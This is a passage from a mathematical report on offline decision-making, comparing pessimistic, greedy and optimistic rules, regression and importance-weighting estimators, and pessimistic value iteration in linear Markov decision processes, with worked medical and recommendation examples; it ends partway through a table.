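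Differencing also discards information. Suppose the only feature equals 1 for a common action and 2 for a rare action that makes up 1% of the records. If the model is right, ordinary regression uses every record to estimate the single weight. The pairwise method uses only contexts that contain both actions, and its estimate has about 100 times the variance of the regression estimate.

Two theorems in the paper make this tradeoff precise. Let there be $N_x$ contexts with $N_a$ recorded actions each, $N=N_xN_a$ records in total, rewards of size at most 1 and noise variance $\sigma^2$. Both theorems bound $\gamma^2$, the mean squared prediction error after centring within each context, which the previous section converted into regret. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, and once $N_x$ is large enough, the bounds are

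$$\gamma^2_{\text{pointwise}}\lesssim\varepsilon_2^2+\frac{e_{\text{between}}\,d}{N_x}+\frac{e_{\max}\,d}{N_x^2}+\frac{(e_{\text{within}}+\sigma^2)\,d}{N}+\frac{\alpha_0^2\,d}{N^2},$$

$$\gamma^2_{\text{pairwise}}\lesssim\frac{\sigma^2 d_C}{N}+\frac{\alpha_C^2\,d_C}{N^2} .$$

The three quantities labelled $e$ come from the residuals of the best linear fit, weighted by the features, and are zero when the reward is linear. One measures variation between contexts, another measures variation within contexts, and $e_{\max}$ measures the largest value. The dimension $d_C$ counts only feature directions that differ between actions in the same context. The constant $\alpha_0$ measures how unusual a single record's features can be, and $\alpha_C$ measures how unusual the difference between two records' features can be. Either constant can be much larger than the other.

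The pointwise bound includes an approximation error, $\varepsilon_2^2$, that does not shrink with more data. The pairwise bound has no such term. Scoring more actions in the same contexts shrinks the within-context term but not the between-context term. When the model is correct, how the two methods compare depends on the features. Simulations with 200 contexts and eight actions per context agree with this. Without a context effect, pointwise regression had lower regret than the pairwise method in every problem where the log included the relevant comparisons. When such comparisons were rare (2% of the sampled actions), the pairwise method overtook pointwise regression as the context effect grew.

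The paper also tests both methods on choosing among a language model's responses. The researchers generated 1,000 responses to each of 1,000 prompts with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model, and represented each response by 3,072 numbers from the model's last layer. The rewards came from three existing reward models, programs trained to rate responses. Linear scorers trained on 800 of the prompts picked responses for the other 200. With 64 or more rated responses per training prompt, the pairwise scorer had significantly lower regret for all three reward models. At 512 responses per prompt, the reductions were 9.7%, 13.0% and 24.0%. These results favour differencing when ratings are plentiful, but "regret" here means the loss in a reward model's rating.

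Differencing removes only errors that all actions in a context share. When $A$ and $B$ are worth 0.50 and $C$ is worth 0.20, the error is specific to $C$, so it remains.

### Importance weighting

The inverse-propensity estimate, introduced earlier as a way to choose $\beta$, uses no reward model and so has no approximation error, but it has higher variance. In the two-treatment example, it correctly estimates that giving everyone treatment 1 is worth 0.50 and giving everyone treatment 2 is worth 0.375. However, it takes about 490 records for this difference to reach twice its standard error, even though the rewards have no noise. Much of the variation comes from the weights, which range from 4/3 to 4.

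For a policy whose actions have probability $p$ in the log, with rewards between 0 and 1, the inverse-propensity estimate has a standard error of at most $1/\sqrt{pN}$. Suppose $p=0.01$ and a linear model's bias for this policy is 0.05. Once the log has more than 40,000 records, the standard error is sure to be smaller than the linear model's bias. This threshold is lower if the bias is larger or the actions are more common in the log.

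The learner can also keep the linear model but weight the squared errors in the regression so that the fit is best on the actions a particular policy would take. In the dose example, a regression for the policy "always give the full dose" would use only the full-dose records. This removes the bias of $5.5\,\varepsilon$ at the full dose and only doubles the variance of the slope, because the low-dose records contain little information about the slope. The new line is wrong by $1.1\,\varepsilon$ at the low dose. Each policy needs its own fit, which makes the search for the best policy harder. Amortila and colleagues point out that reweighting requires knowing the distribution on which the model will be used, while their own method does not require this.

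The doubly robust estimator is a common compromise. It starts from the model's predicted value and adds an inverse-propensity-weighted average of the model's residuals $r_i-\hat r(x_i,a_i)$. The estimate is unbiased if the behaviour probabilities are correct and the model was fitted on separate data. When the model is roughly right, the residuals are small, so the weights add little variance.

### When large errors do no harm

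Most of the upper bounds above grow with the approximation error, but a badly wrong model can still rank the actions correctly. *Bad Values but Good Behavior* (Banerjee and Gopalan, 2026) describes when this happens. In one of its examples, two arms have mean rewards of 20 and 18, and the model has a single feature, equal to 3 for the first arm and 1 for the second. The uniform error is 8.5, more than four times the difference between the arms' mean rewards. Without noise, the least-squares weight lies between $20/3$ and 18, whatever the proportions of the two arms in the data. Since the weight is positive, the model always correctly predicts a higher reward for the first arm.

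For a linear model with $d$ features, one can check this property by fitting the model exactly to each set of $d$ actions with linearly independent features. If every such fit ranks the best action first, then so does least squares on noiseless data with any mix of actions, because the least-squares parameter is always a weighted average of the parameters from those fits. The problem with $C$ worth 0.20 fails this test because the exact fit to $A$ and $B$ ranks $C$ first.

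Banerjee and Gopalan prove that two standard algorithms that keep experimenting have a total regret of order $\sqrt T$ over $T$ rounds on problems well inside this robust set, however large the misspecification. An offline learner gets no such guarantee from a fixed log, but the fact about least squares still applies to its model. With enough data on every action, it could run the test on the average recorded rewards. It can't run the test if nobody has taken one of the actions, because the test requires that action's reward, which the model is supposed to predict.

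## When a penalty beats the greedy choice, and when it does not

Most of the guarantees so far favour the pessimistic rule, but they are upper bounds, and a rule with a worse bound can still make better decisions. Xiao and colleagues found that pessimism is no better than the greedy rule by the most common definition of optimality.

### Fixed counts and the worst case

They study a single context with $K$ arms that share no features. Arm $i$ has $n_i$ records and a mean reward between 0 and 1, and the noise has $R=1$. The learner picks the arm with the highest index

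$$\hat r_i+\frac{b}{\sqrt{n_i}} .$$

A negative $b$ gives the pessimistic rule and $b=0$ the greedy one. A positive $b$ gives an optimistic rule, which favours arms with few records. Optimism makes sense for a learner that can experiment, because trying an uncertain arm yields information, but an offline learner gets no such benefit.

Let $\beta=\sqrt{2\log(K/\delta)}$. With probability at least $1-2\delta$, every estimate is within $\beta/\sqrt{n_i}$ of the true mean. For any $b$ between $-\beta$ and $\beta$, the index is then within $2\beta/\sqrt{n_i}$ of the true mean, so the chosen arm is at most $4\beta/\sqrt{n_{\min}}$ worse than the best one, where $n_{\min}$ is the smallest count. Xiao and colleagues also prove that for any given counts, every rule has a regret of at least a constant times $1/\sqrt{n_{\min}}$ on some problem. The worst-case regret of pessimistic, greedy and optimistic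 rules is therefore within a logarithmic factor of the minimax regret, the lowest worst-case regret any rule can achieve.

This reflects the worst-case criterion more than the rules themselves. Suppose 9,999 records show that one arm is worth 0.5, while the other arm has a single record and is worth either 0 or 1. With normal noise of variance one, any rule picks the wrong arm at least 31% of the time on average over the two cases. A wrong choice loses 0.5, so the rule's expected regret is at least 0.15 in one of them. Since every rule faces this worst case, comparing rules by their worst-case regret hides how differently they behave on other problems.

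### Which data favour which rule

Xiao and colleagues bound the regret on each problem separately to show the differences. The arms are numbered from best to worst, and $\Delta_i$ is the best arm's mean reward minus that of arm $i$.

| Rule | Upper bound on expected regret |
|---|---|
| Pessimistic ($b=-\beta$) | $\min_i\big(\Delta_i+2\beta/\sqrt{n_i}\big)+\delta$ |
| Greedy ($b=0$) | $\min_i\big(\Delta_i+\beta/\sqrt{n_i}+\max_{j>i}\beta/\sqrt{n_j}\big)+\delta$ |
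| Optimistic ($b=\beta$) | $\min_i\big(\Delta_i+\max_{j>i}2\beta/\sqrt{n_j}\big)+\delta$ |

The pessimistic bound is small if one good arm has many records, while the greedy bound also requires many records of every worse arm. The optimistic bound is small if all arms worse than some good arm have many records, even if the good arm itself has few. For each arm $i$, the greedy expression is the average of the pessimistic and optimistic ones, so the greedy bound is always at least as large as the smaller of the other two bounds.

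For example, suppose three treatments are worth 0.8, 0.7 and 0.2, and $\delta=0.01$. No choice can lose more than 0.60, so a bound of 0.60 is uninformative.

| Records of each treatment, best first | Pessimistic | Greedy | Optimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000, 10,000 and 10 | 0.08 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 10, 10,000 and 10 | 0.18 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 10, 10,000 and 10,000 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.08 |

Optimism has the best bound only in the last row, where the doctors neglected the best treatment and nothing else.

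Xiao and colleagues argue that such logs are unusual. If a random subset of $m$ arms has unlimited records and each remaining arm has one, the pessimistic bound is lower than both the optimistic and greedy bounds unless the subset is exactly the $m$ worst arms. With ten arms and five of them well recorded, the chance of that is 1 in 252.

Because bounds can be misleading, they also simulated the rules' actual regret on 100 arms, with means from about 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01 and normal noise of variance one. They averaged 500 runs for each of four logs. The pessimistic rule had the lowest regret in the two logs where 30% of the records came from one arm, either the best or the tenth-best, and the rest were spread evenly. The optimistic rule had the lowest regret in the two logs that contained very few records of the best arm, or of the ten best arms, and covered the others evenly.

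In the last two logs, the loss from pessimism is limited by how good the remaining arms are. With enough data, a pessimistic learner that overlooks only the best arm can choose the second-best and lose 0.01. If it overlooks the ten best arms, it loses 0.10.

A further simulation varied the number of arms. With two arms, the pessimistic and optimistic rules were each best on half of the problems. With more arms, the researchers gave 100 records each to a random half or quarter of them and generated up to 10,000 problems for each number of arms $K$. The share of problems on which pessimism was the best of the three rules quickly approached one as $K$ grew, because a large random subset nearly always contains a good arm. If 50 of 100 arms are well recorded, the best of them is on average the second-best arm overall, so ignoring the rest loses little reward. Having more arms with few records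 also makes it more likely that one of them looks excellent by chance.

### No rule is best on every problem

Theorists often judge learners that experiment by instance optimality, which requires a rule to do nearly as well on each problem as any reasonable rule could. Xiao and colleagues prove that no offline rule can achieve this, even with only two arms.

The proof compares the greedy rule with rules that tilt towards one arm. Suppose each arm has eight records, one arm has a mean reward of 1 and the other 0, and the noise is normal with variance 1. One tilted rule picks arm 1 unless arm 2's average is at least 0.35 higher.

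| Best arm | Greedy regret | Regret of the rule tilted to arm 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Arm 1 | 0.023 | 0.003 |
| Arm 2 | 0.023 | 0.098 |

No rule has a lower regret than the greedy rule's 0.023 in both cases, by the Neyman–Pearson lemma on testing one hypothesis against another. Every rule is therefore far from the best achievable regret in at least one case. When the arms have different numbers of records, the pessimistic rule tilts towards the arm with more, and the optimistic rule tilts towards the arm with fewer.

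Xiao and colleagues conclude that any rule that does well on one problem has "arbitrarily larger regret" than necessary on another. The ratio can be that large even when the regrets themselves are tiny. With 32 records per arm and a tilt of 0.18, the greedy rule's regret is only about 0.00003, although this is 25 times that of the favourably tilted rule. The theorem shows that no rule is best on every problem, but a loss this small would hardly matter to a hospital.

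### A sense in which pessimism is optimal

To distinguish between the rules, we must decide which problems matter most. Xiao and colleagues propose dividing the regret on each problem by the difficulty of estimating the best arm's value when the identity of that arm is known. This difficulty is of order $1/\sqrt{n_*}$, where $n_*$ is the number of records of the best arm. By this measure, pessimism is nearly optimal, because its regret is at most of order $\sqrt{\log N}$ times the difficulty, where $N$ is the total number of records.

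The greedy and optimistic rules have no such limit. For example, if the best arm has a growing number of records and an arm worth 0.1 less has only one record, the greedy rule's regret stays above 0.045 and the optimistic rule's stays above 0.05, even as the difficulty of estimating the best arm's value falls to zero.

This weighting favours pessimism by design, since the central inequality bounds the regret by the uncertainty of the best action. One could just as well divide by the difficulty of estimating the least-recorded inferior arm. The bounds in the table above would then make optimism nearly optimal, and pessimism would fail when the best arm has a single record. Xiao and colleagues therefore present their result as a characterisation of pessimism, which they say works well when the log is informative about the best action's value.

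This result and the optimality results of Rashidinejad and colleagues and of Jin and colleagues can all be true, because they take the worst case over different problems. Rashidinejad and colleagues consider all problems in which the coverage coefficient $C^*$ stays below some limit. If $C^*\le2$, at least half of the records are expected to come from the best arm, so a dataset with 9,999 records of one arm and one record of the other is practically impossible unless the first arm is best. Xiao and colleagues instead fix the counts and let any arm be the best, so their class includes problems in which the best arm has hardly any records. They describe Jin and colleagues' result as using another weighted criterion, one that weights each problem by the variance under the best policy.

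The disagreement is therefore empirical. It depends on whether the people who produced the log chose well often enough that a rare action is probably not the best one.

### The Bayesian case for the greedy rule

An analyst who can say how likely different problems are doesn't need to consider the worst case. The doctoral thesis *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* assumes that the parameter $\theta^*$ comes from a known prior distribution and averages the regret over parameters as well as datasets. By this measure, no rule is better than greedily choosing the action with the highest posterior mean reward, which is the expected reward given the prior and the data.

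Given the log $\mathcal D$ and a context $x$, the expected reward of action $a$ is the posterior mean $\mathbb{E}[r(x,a)\mid\mathcal D]$. The greedy rule chooses the action with the highest posterior mean, so no other rule has a higher expected reward for that context and log. The same therefore holds on average over contexts and logs.

The optimizer's curse also disappears. The last term in the regret identity is the overestimate of the chosen action. The choice depends only on $\mathcal D$ and $x$, and given these, the posterior mean of every action equals its expected reward, so the overestimate averages to zero. Only the error at the best action remains. The thesis bounds the average regret by the posterior uncertainty of the best action, plus a term of order $\sqrt{\log K/N}$. The greedy rule thus has a guarantee that depends on the coverage of a single policy, without any penalty.

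Ridge regression is a special case. If the noise is normal with variance $\sigma^2$, the ridge estimate is the posterior mean under a prior that gives each weight an independent normal distribution with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2/\lambda$. A greedy learner that uses this estimate is then optimal on average over problems whose weights are drawn from that prior.

The argument depends on two assumptions. The first is that the parameter is drawn from the prior. Otherwise the posterior mean no longer equals the expected reward, and the overestimate may not average zero. The second, which the thesis's formula for the posterior uses, is that the recorded contexts and actions are independent of the parameter. This fails if doctors avoid a drug because they have other evidence that it works badly. The drug's rarity in the data is then evidence against it, which the formula does not account for.

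For example, suppose a standard treatment is known to be worth 0.5, and a rarely used one has a single record with noise of variance one. The analyst's prior for the rare treatment is normal with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.5. In the second row of the table, doctors have avoided poor treatments, so the true values of rare treatments have mean 0 and the same standard deviation. The pessimistic learner also uses the analyst's prior, but subtracts one posterior standard deviation (0.45) from its estimate. The table shows average gains over always giving the standard treatment.

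| Average worth of rare treatments | Greedy | Pessimistic |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, as the prior assumes | +0.089 | +0.012 |
| 0 | −0.083 | +0.001 |

The penalty loses most of the possible gain when the prior is right, but it protects against a prior that is too favourable to rare actions. Here, the wrong prior makes the posterior mean of every rare treatment 0.40 too high, and the penalty happens to cancel this error almost exactly.

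A Bayesian can reply that the analyst should put such doubts into the prior. If the analyst gives both rows some probability, the posterior mean under the combined prior again beats every other rule on average, but this requires a good estimate of how competent the earlier doctors were. The thesis reports that its method still performed well in experiments with imperfect priors, and leaves formal guarantees under a wrong prior as an open question.

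Petrik, Tennenholtz and Ghavamzadeh (2023), in *Bayesian Regret Minimization in Offline Bandits*, go further and argue that pessimism is inherently unsuited to minimising regret in the Bayesian setting. They measure regret by the level it stays below with high posterior probability, such as 90%. In a simple version of their argument, one treatment is known to be worth exactly 0, and a newer one has a posterior mean of $s$ and a posterior standard deviation of $s$. A penalty of one standard deviation gives both treatments an index of 0. The 90% level of regret is $2.28s$ if the learner takes the known treatment, because the new one may turn out to be much better, but only $0.28s$ if it takes the new one.

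Regret counts missed gains as fully as losses, so an uncertain action's possible upside matters. The ranking changes if the aim is to maximize the reward that the learner can guarantee with 90% confidence, which is 0 for the known treatment and $-0.28s$ for the new one. Petrik and colleagues agree that a lower confidence bound is the right tool for that aim.

In their simulations, with between 4 and 50 features, the greedy rule had lower regret than an existing pessimistic algorithm. That algorithm's theoretical penalty is extreme, subtracting 24 posterior standard deviations at 50 features and 90% confidence. However, the researchers also tried other penalty scales, and none beat the greedy rule. Their own method, which minimises an upper bound on the regret and may randomise between actions, did better than both the greedy rule and the pessimistic algorithm. All of these tests gave the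 learner the correct prior, so they do not show how the rules compare when the prior is wrong.

### Clear margins and faster rates

The greedy rule can also do much better than its usual bound when the best action wins clearly in most contexts. Let $\Delta(x)$ be the margin in context $x$, meaning the best action's reward minus that of the next-best action. Hu, Kallus and Uehara (2021), in *Fast Rates for the Regret of Offline Reinforcement Learning*, assume that small margins are rare. In the one-step case, their condition is

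$$\Pr\big(0<\Delta(x)\le t\big)\le(t/t_0)^\alpha\quad\text{for all }t>0 .$$

Every problem satisfies this with $\alpha=0$. When rewards are linear in continuous contexts whose density is bounded, $\alpha=1$. With finitely many contexts, there is a smallest positive margin, so $\alpha$ is infinite.

Suppose the estimation error for every context and action is of order $\epsilon_N$, with larger errors exponentially unlikely. The greedy rule picks the wrong action mainly in contexts whose margin is about $\epsilon_N$ or less. Such contexts make up a fraction of order $\epsilon_N^\alpha$, and each mistake there loses about $\epsilon_N$ in reward, so the regret is of order $\epsilon_N^{1+\alpha}$. In linear problems with $\epsilon_N$ of order $1/\sqrt N$ and $\alpha=1$, the regret falls like $1/N$. When $\alpha$ is infinite, it falls exponentially.

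Suppose there are two actions with margins spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the estimated difference between the actions has a normal error with standard deviation 0.1. The average regret is about $0.1^2/4=0.0025$, while a bound based only on the size of the error would be of order 0.1. Quadrupling the data halves the error and cuts the regret to a quarter.

Hu and colleagues checked the $1/N$ rate in a simulated multi-step problem where the behaviour policy took each of two actions equally often. They used between 64 and 512 records, with 70 repetitions for each size. On a log-log scale, regret fell with a slope of $-0.96$, close to the $-1$ that a $1/N$ rate implies and about twice as steep as the $-1/2$ of the usual bounds.

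However, the estimates must be accurate for every action, including those a good policy never takes. In the earlier two-armed example, the margin is 1, but the greedy rule's regret never falls below 0.15 because the poor arm has only one record.

A pessimistic learner benefits from clear margins too, and the central inequality shows why. If the penalty $\Gamma$ is valid, the learned action in context $x$ is at most $2\Gamma(x,\pi^*(x))$ worse than the best. A wrong choice costs at least $\Delta(x)$, so the learner can make a mistake only where $\Delta(x)\le2\Gamma(x,\pi^*(x))$. If the penalty at the best action never exceeds $\gamma$, the regret is at most

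$$2\gamma\left(\frac{2\gamma}{t_0}\right)^{\alpha} .$$

The exponent is again $1+\alpha$, and the log needs to cover only the best policy well. Clear margins therefore make a penalty less necessary when the log covers all actions well, but they do not in themselves favour the greedy rule.

*Fast Convergence of Policy Regret in Learning Stochastic Optimal Control* (2026) later obtains fast rates for greedy policies in control problems. It combines a margin condition with an assumption about how quickly value falls as an action moves away from the best one, and proves a matching lower bound.

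### Tests on ranking and recommendation data

Search engines and recommendation systems are a natural test for these arguments because they show some items far more often than others. Cief and colleagues took the ten most frequent queries from a public Yandex search log and kept the top four positions of each results page. They fitted a click model to the full log and treated it as the true model. They then drew 1,000 records, simulated new clicks, and compared the value of each method's chosen list with that of the best list. They repeated this 500 times for each of three click models.

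The pessimistic rule came closer to the best list than the greedy rule did at almost every confidence level tested. Inverse-propensity methods matched the pessimistic rule only in the click model where a list's value is a sum over its items.

In a second test, they chose the confidence level on the first five days of the log and used the other 23 days for the comparison. They chose a modest penalty, scoring each item at the 10% quantile of its posterior, roughly 1.3 standard deviations below the mean. They varied the sample from 50 to 500,000 records, and the penalty's advantage over the greedy rule was largest at 50,000. With very small samples, nearly all items are uncertain, so a penalty does little to separate them.

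A penalty did not always make up for a wrong click model. When clicks followed one model and the pessimistic learner assumed another, an inverse-propensity method did better. When the two models were swapped, the pessimistic learner did best, while its greedy counterpart only tied with the inverse-propensity methods. The clicks in these tests were simulated, but the lists came from a working search engine that already tends to show good results. The bounds of Xiao and colleagues favour pessimism for this kind of log.

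Cief and colleagues also cite Jeunen and Goethals (2021), who found that lower confidence bounds from a Bayesian reward model robustly improved recommendations in systems that recommend one item at a time.

The more recent *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* compares priors in a simulated recommender with 100 or 1,000 films, built from a million MovieLens ratings. A greedy learner whose prior grouped similar films earned more than a greedy learner with a plain prior, and more than inverse-propensity and doubly robust methods. The test included no pessimistic reward model. The logged films were also chosen uniformly at random, so no film was systematically neglected and a penalty would have had less to correct. In another chapter, with datasets of up to a million actions, optimising an easier objective produced better policies than optimising a more accurate estimate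 of policy value. At that scale, ease of optimisation may matter more than the penalty.

### Choosing a rule

The choice between the greedy and penalized rules matters only in contexts where they pick different actions. There, the greedy rule has usually picked an action with few records, and whether the penalty helps depends on why the records are few.

A penalty is sensible if doctors avoided a drug because they had reason to think it worked badly. The case is stronger when there are many rarely used actions, since one of them will probably look good by chance, and when the hospital needs a result it can promise in advance. A penalty of one or two standard errors is a better starting point than the theoretical value.

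The greedy rule is preferable when the log covers all plausible actions about equally well, for example because a trial assigned them at random. It also suits an action that is rarely used only because it is new, provided the analyst has a credible prior and shrinks the estimate towards it. A news site that makes thousands of such choices and cares about its average click rate can accept some bad ones, because a penalty would make it miss good new articles too.

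Optimism is hard to justify for a single, final decision, because it helps only if earlier decision makers neglected the best actions and thoroughly recorded the bad ones. It becomes reasonable if the learner can keep collecting data after deployment. *Balancing optimism and pessimism in offline-to-online learning* (2025) shows that an optimistic rule has nearly the lowest possible worst-case regret in that setting, whereas the pessimistic rule does badly when the best arm has the fewest offline records.

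## Decisions in several steps: what linearity must then mean

So far, this report has treated each decision separately, but many real decisions come in sequences. A treatment this week affects the patient's condition next week, so its value depends partly on what the doctors do then.

The standard model is a Markov decision process, or MDP, which runs for a fixed number of steps $H$, the horizon. At step $h$, the learner sees a state $x_h$ (called a context in the one-step problem), takes an action $a_h$ and receives a reward with mean $r_h(x_h,a_h)$. All rewards lie between 0 and 1. The next state is drawn from a distribution that depends only on the current state and action. The dataset holds $K$ trajectories, each recording all $H$ steps of one run, such as one patient's course of treatment.

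The value $V_h^\pi(x)$ is the total reward that policy $\pi$ earns on average from step $h$ onwards, starting in state $x$. The action value $Q_h^\pi(x,a)$ is the same total when the first action is $a$ and the policy takes over afterwards. The Bellman backup turns a value function for the next step into action values for the current one:

$$(\mathbb B_hV)(x,a)=r_h(x,a)+\mathbb E\big[V(x_{h+1})\mid x_h=x,\,a_h=a\big].$$

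The best achievable values satisfy $Q_h^*=\mathbb B_hV_{h+1}^*$ and $V_h^*(x)=\max_aQ_h^*(x,a)$, with $V_{H+1}^*=0$. Anyone who knew the rewards and transition probabilities could compute these values backwards from the last step. An offline learner has to estimate each backup by regression, using the recorded reward plus the estimated value of the next state as the target.

### Why linear rewards are no longer enough

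The average of this target is the backup of the estimated value function, so the backup has to be linear in the features. A linear reward does not guarantee this. Suppose a patient's chance of being well next week is 20% without a drug, 80% at half dose and 20% at full dose. Being well is worth 1, and the features are a constant and the dose. This week's reward is zero at every dose and therefore linear, but the value is not linear in the dose. If the three doses are equally common in the log, the best-fitting line predicts 0.4 for all of them, so the fit does not show that the half dose is best.

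Jin and colleagues rule this out by assuming a linear MDP, in which the transition probabilities are linear too:

$$P_h(x'\mid x,a)=\phi(x,a)^\top\mu_h(x'),\qquad r_h(x,a)=\phi(x,a)^\top\theta_h .$$

Here $\mu_h(x')$ is an unknown vector of $d$ numbers for each possible next state. For any function $V$ of the next state,

$$(\mathbb B_hV)(x,a)=\phi(x,a)^\top\Big(\theta_h+\sum_{x'}\mu_h(x')V(x')\Big).$$

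The backup of every function is therefore linear, including functions that an algorithm computes from noisy data. With one feature per state-action pair, every MDP with finitely many states and actions is linear. With fewer features, the assumption is strong because it limits the rank of the matrix of transition probabilities to at most $d$.

### Pessimistic value iteration

Jin and colleagues' algorithm, pessimistic value iteration, starts with $\hat V_{H+1}=0$ and works backwards. At each step $h$ it does the following.

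1. It builds the design matrix $\Lambda_h$ from the step-$h$ records of all trajectories.
2. It estimates the backup by ridge regression on the step-$h$ features. The target for each trajectory $\tau$ is $r_h^\tau+\hat V_{h+1}(x_{h+1}^\tau)$, and the result is a weight vector $\hat w_h$.
3. It computes the penalty $\Gamma_h(x,a)=\beta\,w_h(x,a)$, where $w_h(x,a)$ is the uncertainty width under $\Lambda_h$.
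4. It subtracts the penalty from the estimate $\phi(x,a)^\top\hat w_h$ and clips the result to between 0 and $H-h+1$, the range of the remaining reward. This gives the index $\hat Q_h(x,a)$.
5. It sets $\hat\pi_h(x)$ to the action with the highest index and $\hat V_h(x)$ to that index.

With $H=1$, this is the pointwise rule from earlier sections, apart from the clipping.

A two-week example shows what the penalty does. In week 1, patients receive either a drug, which always leaves them stable, or an operation, which always leaves them frail. Rewards come only in week 2. Each combination of state and treatment has its own feature, and $\lambda=\beta=1$.

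| State in week 2 | Treatment | Records | True mean reward | Estimate | Width | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Standard care | 99 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Frail | Standard care | 24 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Frail | Rare therapy | 3 | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.20 |

Without a penalty, the learner estimates the value of a frail patient at 0.70 and a stable one at 0.50. After a little shrinkage, its week-1 estimates are 0.675 for the operation and 0.495 for the drug. It therefore chooses the operation and then the rare therapy, which earns 0.35 on average, when the drug would have led to 0.50. The learner makes the wrong choice in week 1 because of three lucky records in week 2, even though the log has 126 records for the week-1 choice.

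With the penalty, the value is 0.40 for a stable patient and 0.20 for a frail one. The week-1 indices are $0.396-0.100=0.296$ for the drug and $0.193-0.189=0.004$ for the operation, so the learner picks the drug.

### The multi-step regret identity

The one-step identity extends to this setting if the prediction error becomes a backup error,

$$\iota_h(x,a)=(\mathbb B_h\hat V_{h+1})(x,a)-\hat Q_h(x,a).$$

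This is the amount by which the index falls short of the true backup of the learner's own next-step values. From a starting state $x$, the regret is

$$V_1^*(x)-V_1^{\hat\pi}(x)=\underbrace{\sum_{h=1}^H\mathbb E_{\pi^*}[\iota_h]}_{\text{intrinsic uncertainty}}+\underbrace{\sum_{h=1}^H\mathbb E_{\pi^*}\big[\hat Q_h-\hat V_h\big]}_{\text{optimization error}}-\underbrace{\sum_{h=1}^H\mathbb E_{\hat\pi}[\iota_h]}_{\text{spurious correlation}} .$$

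The expectations run over the states and actions that each policy would meet in the true MDP. To prove the identity, take any policy $\pi$ and add up $r_h+\hat V_{h+1}(x_{h+1})-\hat V_h(x_h)$ over the steps. The estimated values cancel in pairs, which leaves the total reward minus $\hat V_1(x)$. Taking expectations gives

$$V_1^\pi(x)-\hat V_1(x)=\sum_{h=1}^H\mathbb E_\pi\big[\iota_h+\hat Q_h-\hat V_h\big].$$

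The result follows by subtracting the version for $\hat\pi$, where $\hat Q_h=\hat V_h$, from the version for $\pi^*$. For the greedy learner in the two-week example, the three terms are 0.005, $-0.18$ and 0.325, which add up to the regret of 0.15.

If the penalty is at least as large as the regression error at every step, state and action, then $0\le\iota_h\le2\Gamma_h$, and the same argument as for a single decision gives

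$$V_1^*(x)-V_1^{\hat\pi}(x)\le2\sum_{h=1}^H\mathbb E_{\pi^*}\big[\Gamma_h(x_h,a_h)\big].$$

This is the central inequality summed over the steps. In the example, the bound is $2\times(0.10+0.10)=0.40$. The sum includes only the states and actions on the best policy's path, so a rare therapy for frail patients does not affect the bound if the best policy never makes anyone frail.

### The penalty scale and the rate

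In a linear MDP, Jin and colleagues prove that the penalty is large enough with probability at least $1-\delta$ when $\lambda=1$ and

$$\beta=c\,dH\sqrt{\log(2dHK/\delta)},$$

where $c$ is a constant that they do not specify. The log may come from a learning algorithm that adapted its actions along the way, as long as each reward and next state follow the MDP's distributions given the past.

The factor $H$ is there because the targets can be as large as $H$. The factor $d$ is larger than the $\sqrt d$ of the one-step ellipsoid because $\hat V_{h+1}$ depends on the same trajectories as the regression that uses it. For a fixed function $V$, the difference between $V(x_{h+1})$ and its expectation is mean-zero noise. But a function fitted to the same data may be high at exactly the next states that occur in the log, so the proof covers every value function the algorithm could produce. Each is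 determined by $d$ weights and a $d\times d$ matrix, so a fine grid of such functions has about $e^{d^2}$ members, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. A union bound over the grid puts $d^2$ under the square root, which gives the factor $d$.

For a rate, suppose the log covers the best policy at every step, in the sense that $\Lambda_h\succeq I+cK\,\mathbb E_{\pi^*}[\phi\phi^\top]$ for some constant $c$ and every starting state. The average width at each step is then at most $\sqrt{d/(cK)}$, as with a single decision. Multiplying by $2\beta$ and adding up $H$ steps gives a regret of order

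$$\frac{d^{3/2}H^2}{\sqrt K}$$

up to a logarithmic factor. With $d=10$ and $H=5$, and with all constants and logarithms set to one, it takes 2.5 million trajectories to bring this expression down to 0.5, a tenth of the largest possible total reward. If the best policy's features span only a small, fixed number of dimensions, $d^{3/2}$ becomes $d$.

Jin and colleagues also prove a lower bound. For every algorithm there is a linear MDP and a dataset for which the expected ratio of the regret to $\sum_h\mathbb E_{\pi^*}[w_h]$ is at least a constant. The upper and lower bounds therefore differ by the factor $\beta$, which is of order $dH$. The proof uses a problem in which only the first action matters. That action leads either to a state that gives reward 1 at every later step or to one that gives no reward, and the actions differ only in the probability of reaching the good state. This is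 a bandit with delayed reward, so the lower bound does not show whether longer sequences of decisions are harder.

### Reducing the extra factors

Sample splitting removes the extra $\sqrt d$. The learner divides the trajectories into $H$ equal groups and uses a different group for each step, so $\hat V_{h+1}$ is independent of the data in the step-$h$ regression. The penalty scale falls to order $\sqrt d\,H$, but each regression has only $K/H$ trajectories, which makes the widths about $\sqrt H$ times larger. Overall, splitting divides the bound by about $\sqrt{d/H}$, so it helps only when there are more features than steps. With 100 features and five steps, the bound improves by a factor of about 4.5.

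Good coverage of all feature directions also reduces the effect of the union bound's extra factor. The estimate $\hat V_{h+1}$ is then close to $V_{h+1}^*$, which does not depend on the data. The proof needs the union bound only for the small difference between them, so the extra factor multiplies a term that soon becomes negligible as the dataset grows.

Variance weighting reduces the factor $H$. A policy's total reward lies between 0 and $H$, so its variance is at most $H^2/4$. This variance is the sum of the variances from the $H$ steps, so they average at most $H/4$. A worst-case bound allows $H^2/4$ at every step. In the two-week example, the week-1 transitions are deterministic and the week-1 regression has no noise, yet the standard algorithm subtracts a full penalty in week 1.

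Yin and colleagues use estimated variances as weights in pessimistic value iteration. They point out that the regression itself has to use the weights, because applying a Bernstein inequality to the unweighted regression gives no improvement. A refined version of their algorithm nearly matches the worst-case lower bound, which applies to a class of hard problems. They leave open whether any method can be nearly optimal on each problem separately. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2022) also studies linear MDPs and extends the analysis to two-player games. Both papers assume that the data cover every feature direction.

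### Four meanings of linearity

Since a linear MDP is such a strong assumption, theorists have looked for weaker ones.

| Assumption | What must be linear in the features |
|---|---|
| Linear MDP | The backup of every function of the next state |
| Bellman completeness | The backup of every function $\max_a\phi(x,a)^\top\theta$ |
| All-policy linear realizability | The action values $Q_h^\pi$ of every policy |
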